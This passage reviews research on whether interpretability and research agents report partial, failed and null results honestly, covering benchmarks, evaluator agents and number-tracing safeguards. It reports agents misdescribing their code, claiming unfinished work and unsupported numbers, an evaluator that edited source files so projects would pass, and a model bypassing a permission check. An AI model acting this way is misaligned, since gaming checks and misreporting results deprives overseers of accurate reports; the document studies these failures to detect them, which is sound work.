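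The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome the agents were supposed to predict. The study therefore did not test activation patching or the circuit searches built on it. It is also unclear how much the predictions could have improved, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them. Even after Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on thousands of these questions, those models did only about as well as a strong model reading the transcript.

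The finding matters for system cards, the documents in which developers report what they know about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, and Karvonen and colleagues write in a post about the study that their results neither validate nor invalidate that use. System cards tend to cover more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, which the activations may represent more clearly. The cards also often concern what a model believed at the time, and a tool might detect a belief without identifying what caused the behaviour.

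The claim that a model considered its bypass of a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have refrained, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such claims as only suggestive when they are based on tool readings, and testing them by intervention where possible. They add that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. The same caution applies when a tool reports nothing, because a tool that rarely reports causes will usually fail to report a real one.

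### A model null statement

A good null statement separates what a search failed to find from what nobody has looked for. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 biomedical review, does this for published studies. It uses different wording for a study its search didn't identify, a result the identified studies didn't report, and a measurement nobody has made. It also gives the date of its last search, so a single paper published before that date could prove a null statement wrong.

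A null statement about a model should likewise say what the researchers sought, where they looked, how sensitive the search was and what remains possible. For the copying study, it might read:

The search for separate circuits for copying rare and common words found no large difference between them. It used ACDC with resampling and covered connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The same pipeline distinguished two planted rules in all six small transformers tested, so with 95% confidence it detects differences that large at least 61% of the time. In the Pythia models, the transfer test had a nominal 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It detected advantages of 0.016 to 0.029, but their cause is uncertain. The models may still treat rare words differently at particular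 token positions or through features inside a component. The search did not cover prompts with worked examples.

When the model clearly has the behaviour, the statement should begin with that fact. A hypothetical example is: "The model answers 99% of these prompts correctly, so it has some mechanism for the task. The search found no circuit of up to 1,000 edges with a faithfulness of 85% under the stated specification, although it recovered 20 of 20 planted circuits of that size." If someone later finds a circuit of 900 edges that reaches 85% under the same specification, then the search missed it. A circuit of 5,000 edges would be compatible with the statement, as would a compact mechanism made of features that the graph didn't include.

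## Do AI research agents report partial and empty results accurately?

A pruning algorithm returns a list of edges and a score, and a person decides what to claim from them, whereas a research agent writes the claim itself. The agent may present a circuit that reproduces part of a behaviour as the full explanation of it, or treat a search that stopped early as evidence that nothing was there. These errors are hard to spot in the text because the agent can describe a guess about an attention head in the same way as a well-tested result.

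### Agreement with published explanations

Researchers usually test such an agent by checking whether it reaches the same answers as human experts. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits, ranging from 8 to 64 attention heads, that other researchers had already found and explained. The agent designed its own experiments, averaging 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component, and then grouped components with similar descriptions.

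A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read a fixed batch of results and ran no experiments. The measure is also lenient. GPT-5 had only two to seven published roles to choose from for each circuit, so even a vague description could match the right one. The score also didn't depend on whether the agent had tested what it wrote.

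The expert labels used to grade agents can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The earlier researchers had treated a partial pattern as a complete description of the head, and an agent that reported the pattern accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

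An agent may also know the answer in advance. When Haklay and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Such an agent can fill gaps in its evidence with what it has read, making a partial result look complete.

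To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones in the proportion

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

Accuracy on the indirect object task hardly fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent was using the evidence, since an agent relying only on recall would have stayed accurate at any noise level. The results before the drop are harder to interpret, because the agent may have detected the pattern despite the noise or relied on memory when the evidence was poor. An agent that reported accurately would also have become less confident as the noise increased, but the experiment measured only whether the answers were right.

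### A score that needs no expert answer

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score an agent's groups of heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

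½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the swap moves the model's next-token probabilities. A silhouette score then compares distances within groups to distances between groups. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
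| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on every task, though usually worse than the published ones. Groups with higher scores also agreed more closely with the published groups on four of the five tasks, but there was no such relationship on the indirect object task in Pythia-160M.

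The measure covers only attention heads, and the score doesn't depend on the groups' descriptions. An agent could therefore score well by grouping the heads correctly while being wrong about what they do. An agent that had memorised the published groups would also score well. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench. It covers 163 components, whose roles follow from the programs the transformers were trained to carry out. The tasks are varied and exclude indirect object identification, which reduces the risk that an agent already knows the answers, though InterpBench is public. The researchers' agent, HyVE, gives each component a one-sentence description and one of five tags, such as "aggregator" for a head that counts or averages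 over positions. It also works out what task the whole circuit performs. The last column of the table shows how well people thought the planned experiments would have tested the hypotheses, based on a sample of 17 components.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score (0–1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
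| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the tags can often be guessed without examining a network. In this benchmark, every attention head is either an "aggregator" or a "router", and most MLP blocks are "mappers". Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP block a mapper would be right 64% of the time.

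The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code crashed, so it often had no usable result. Other plans tested only part of the hypothesis. For example, one agent hypothesized that an MLP block detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disturb the block and see whether performance fell, which could show that the block mattered but not that it used earlier words.

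The final scores depend very little on whether a test took place. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, tag accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points for the three stronger models and rose by 1 point for Qwen. They also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks with the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as HyVE did (77%) but ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

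Success on these small networks may not carry over to ordinary language models. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components from a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark, but here it got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

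### How an untested hypothesis reaches the summary

HyVE's published procedure and prompts show how a failed test can disappear from the final account.

1. The agent has five attempts to run the code for each test. If they all fail, it must decide using whatever evidence it has. It can answer only "support" or "refute", and its instructions are to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous. A correct hypothesis can therefore fail because of a programming error.
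2. The hypothesis that the agent keeps after three unsuccessful rounds is normally one that it has just marked as refuted.
3. The next prompt asks for a tag for each component "based on its validated hypothesis". The required answer consists of a tag and a one-sentence description, with no field for doubt.
4. The last prompt includes the statement "All components have been validated and classified" and asks how information flows through the circuit. If the mechanisms conflict with the input–output examples, the agent must give priority to the examples.

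A refuted hypothesis enters the summary as a validated one unless the text passed between stages includes a warning. Prioritizing the examples probably makes the task description more accurate, but it also hides a sign that the mechanism is wrong. Khan and colleagues count the unresolved components in their own analysis and advise keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. Labeling each component "supported", "refuted" or "test did not run" would be a simple way to do this.

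Agents lose information in other ways during long investigations. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to explain the features of a sparse autoencoder. In several runs it found a correct explanation, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. On one feature it reworded its explanation 45 times for a 2% gain in score, without investigating any further. Its final explanations improved when it could save findings and reread them before writing.

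This was partly due to the scoring method, which measured how well another model could use an explanation to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Human experts, who took care to cover exceptions, scored 58%, and the agent scored 81%. For one feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human one that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The comparison used only 27 features from one small model. Still, an agent that tries to raise such a score will tend to drop the qualifications that make a partial explanation accurate.

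### Checking the code as well as the report

A reader who has only the final report can't see which tests failed. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that also reads the plan, code and data and reruns the experiments. The paper applies it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten.

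One agent studying the indirect object task concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its circuit had a logit difference of −4.2% of the full model's, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents reach such conclusions by recalling the published work. Another agent claimed to have found an important circuit for unanswerable questions, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

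At least one error made the result look worse than it was. An agent studying acronyms computed its main score on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this. It reported 0.66, but the score on the full dataset was 0.72.

About 80% of the projects failed at least one coherence check, and over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these faults were fairly minor, such as missing software packages or significance tests, and the human-written projects had them too. More seriously, 23% of the projects did not adequately justify their conclusions.

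Human experts using the same checklists found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code. The 51 extra problems call for some caution because only one person, an author of the paper, judged each project, and because a problem counted if any one of three automated runs reported it, which lengthens the list. However, the experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

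MechEvalAgent missed 20 problems. In one of them, a neuron's reported effect across several tasks came from translation alone. In early runs, the evaluator also had some of the faults it was meant to detect, sometimes playing down negative evidence or editing source files so that a project would pass. Stricter prompts and limits on file access mostly stopped this.

### False claims of success in other fields

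Few people have audited interpretability agents in this way, but there is more evidence about research agents in general. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) gave eight machine-learning tasks to an agent that was prompted to criticise its own work. The agent claimed success on all eight, but verification confirmed none. This may exaggerate how much work was missing, because the agent did not have to log evidence. When software checked for a finished run and the required files, two tasks failed. When the software also checked the success criteria before each run, it confirmed seven tasks and blocked the eighth because its criteria were malformed. Chen used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

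Newer agents still make such errors. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 submissions, 90 misdescribed what their code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed.

These failures were much rarer in the best agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity checks on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. They also found little sign of deliberate cheating, since agents failed the checks for hard-coded results only about 1% of the time. They traced a sample of numbers back to the agents' files, and of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values that had been mislabeled. For example, an agent might report the baseline's result as the new method's, or one run's result as the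 average of three.

Mistakes like these would be hard to notice in a paper about circuits, because one circuit can have very different faithfulness scores under different ablations, and a score reported for the wrong ablation would still look plausible.

An agent can also report its numbers correctly but explain them incorrectly. *Position* (2026) describes 15 agents that looked for a way to identify particles from timing data. Four defended their proposals with physics that their own data contradicted. Two others found a measure that worked only under some conditions and reported that limitation.

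### Negative results that came too early

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, which began with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They read the logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents misreported their work five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check it, caught every case.

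However, the agents concluded too much from their failures. One was asked to design a way for a model that works on tables of data to detect when the kind of data it receives has changed. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had treated failures in a few weak experiments as evidence that no detector could exist.

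Its own automated reviewer raised the same objection. When criticized, both agents tended to narrow their claims and add caveats instead of running stronger tests. The original authors rejected both papers.

Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the intended work. The paper reserves that term for deception, and by that definition the agents were honest. The set-up may have encouraged the behaviour, because the agents had to produce a paper and a negative result was perhaps the easiest one to write.

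Opus 4.8 was also tested in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 papers passed the integrity checks. This is compatible with the finding of Kirgis and colleagues, because they were looking for deception, whereas a paper would fail the benchmark's checks for reporting ten runs when there had been nine. An agent can describe its work carelessly without intending to mislead anyone. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about accuracy than the case studies, which are more informative about intent.

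### Experiments that would settle the matter

Testing agents on unpublished circuits would prevent them from recalling published answers. Researchers who had found a circuit but not yet announced it could give it to an agent, then grade the agent's explanation and its account of what remained unexplained. Kirgis and colleagues' case studies show that this kind of test is practical but slow, since experts can spend days on each review.

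Agents also need to be tested on cases where there is nothing to find. HyVE's prompt states that every component it receives matters to the task, and Haklay and colleagues' agent saw only components from published circuits. The main experiments in both studies therefore could not measure how often an agent invents a role for an irrelevant component. Khan and colleagues' study of Llama-3-8B included some redundant components, and Claude and GPT-5.4 generally distinguished them from the necessary ones. But the study covered only ten components. A larger test would mix relevant components with irrelevant ones, or networks with and without a planted mechanism. It would count both false findings and missed ones, so that an agent could not score well by always reporting "nothing found".

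The score should also depend on how sure the agent says it is. Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave a tentative answer the same credit as a confident one. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability that a claim is correct and *o* is 1 if it turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an agent is right about 60% of components. If it always states a probability of 0.9, its score is 0.33. If it states 0.6, its score is 0.24, so it gains by admitting how uncertain it is. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, cite evidence that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain. Such a test should therefore include cases where the evidence is weak or missing.

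### Safeguards that researchers have tried

The best-tested safeguard is a separate check of where each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program searches the agent's files for each reported value and compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Searching for the value alone is not enough, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in their samples.

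But the program certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a number it can't certify needs a human check and shouldn't count as false. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

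A verdict on a whole paper depends more on which model gives it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 submissions with the same rubric, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. A report that cites an automated check should therefore name the model that ran it.

None of these studies compared reports written with and without a full log of failed experiments, so the benefit of such logs is less certain. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, though, the log showed how quickly the agent had given up on its six approaches. Such logs are also uncommon. Ding and colleagues found that of 24 research systems, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

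*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents to try to refute hypotheses rather than to build narratives around positive results. An agent should apply the same scepticism to its null results. A positive control might have exposed the weak argument that no detector could exist, by showing whether the agent's experiments could recognise a working detector. Tracing numbers to their source would not have exposed it, since every number in the argument might have been correct.
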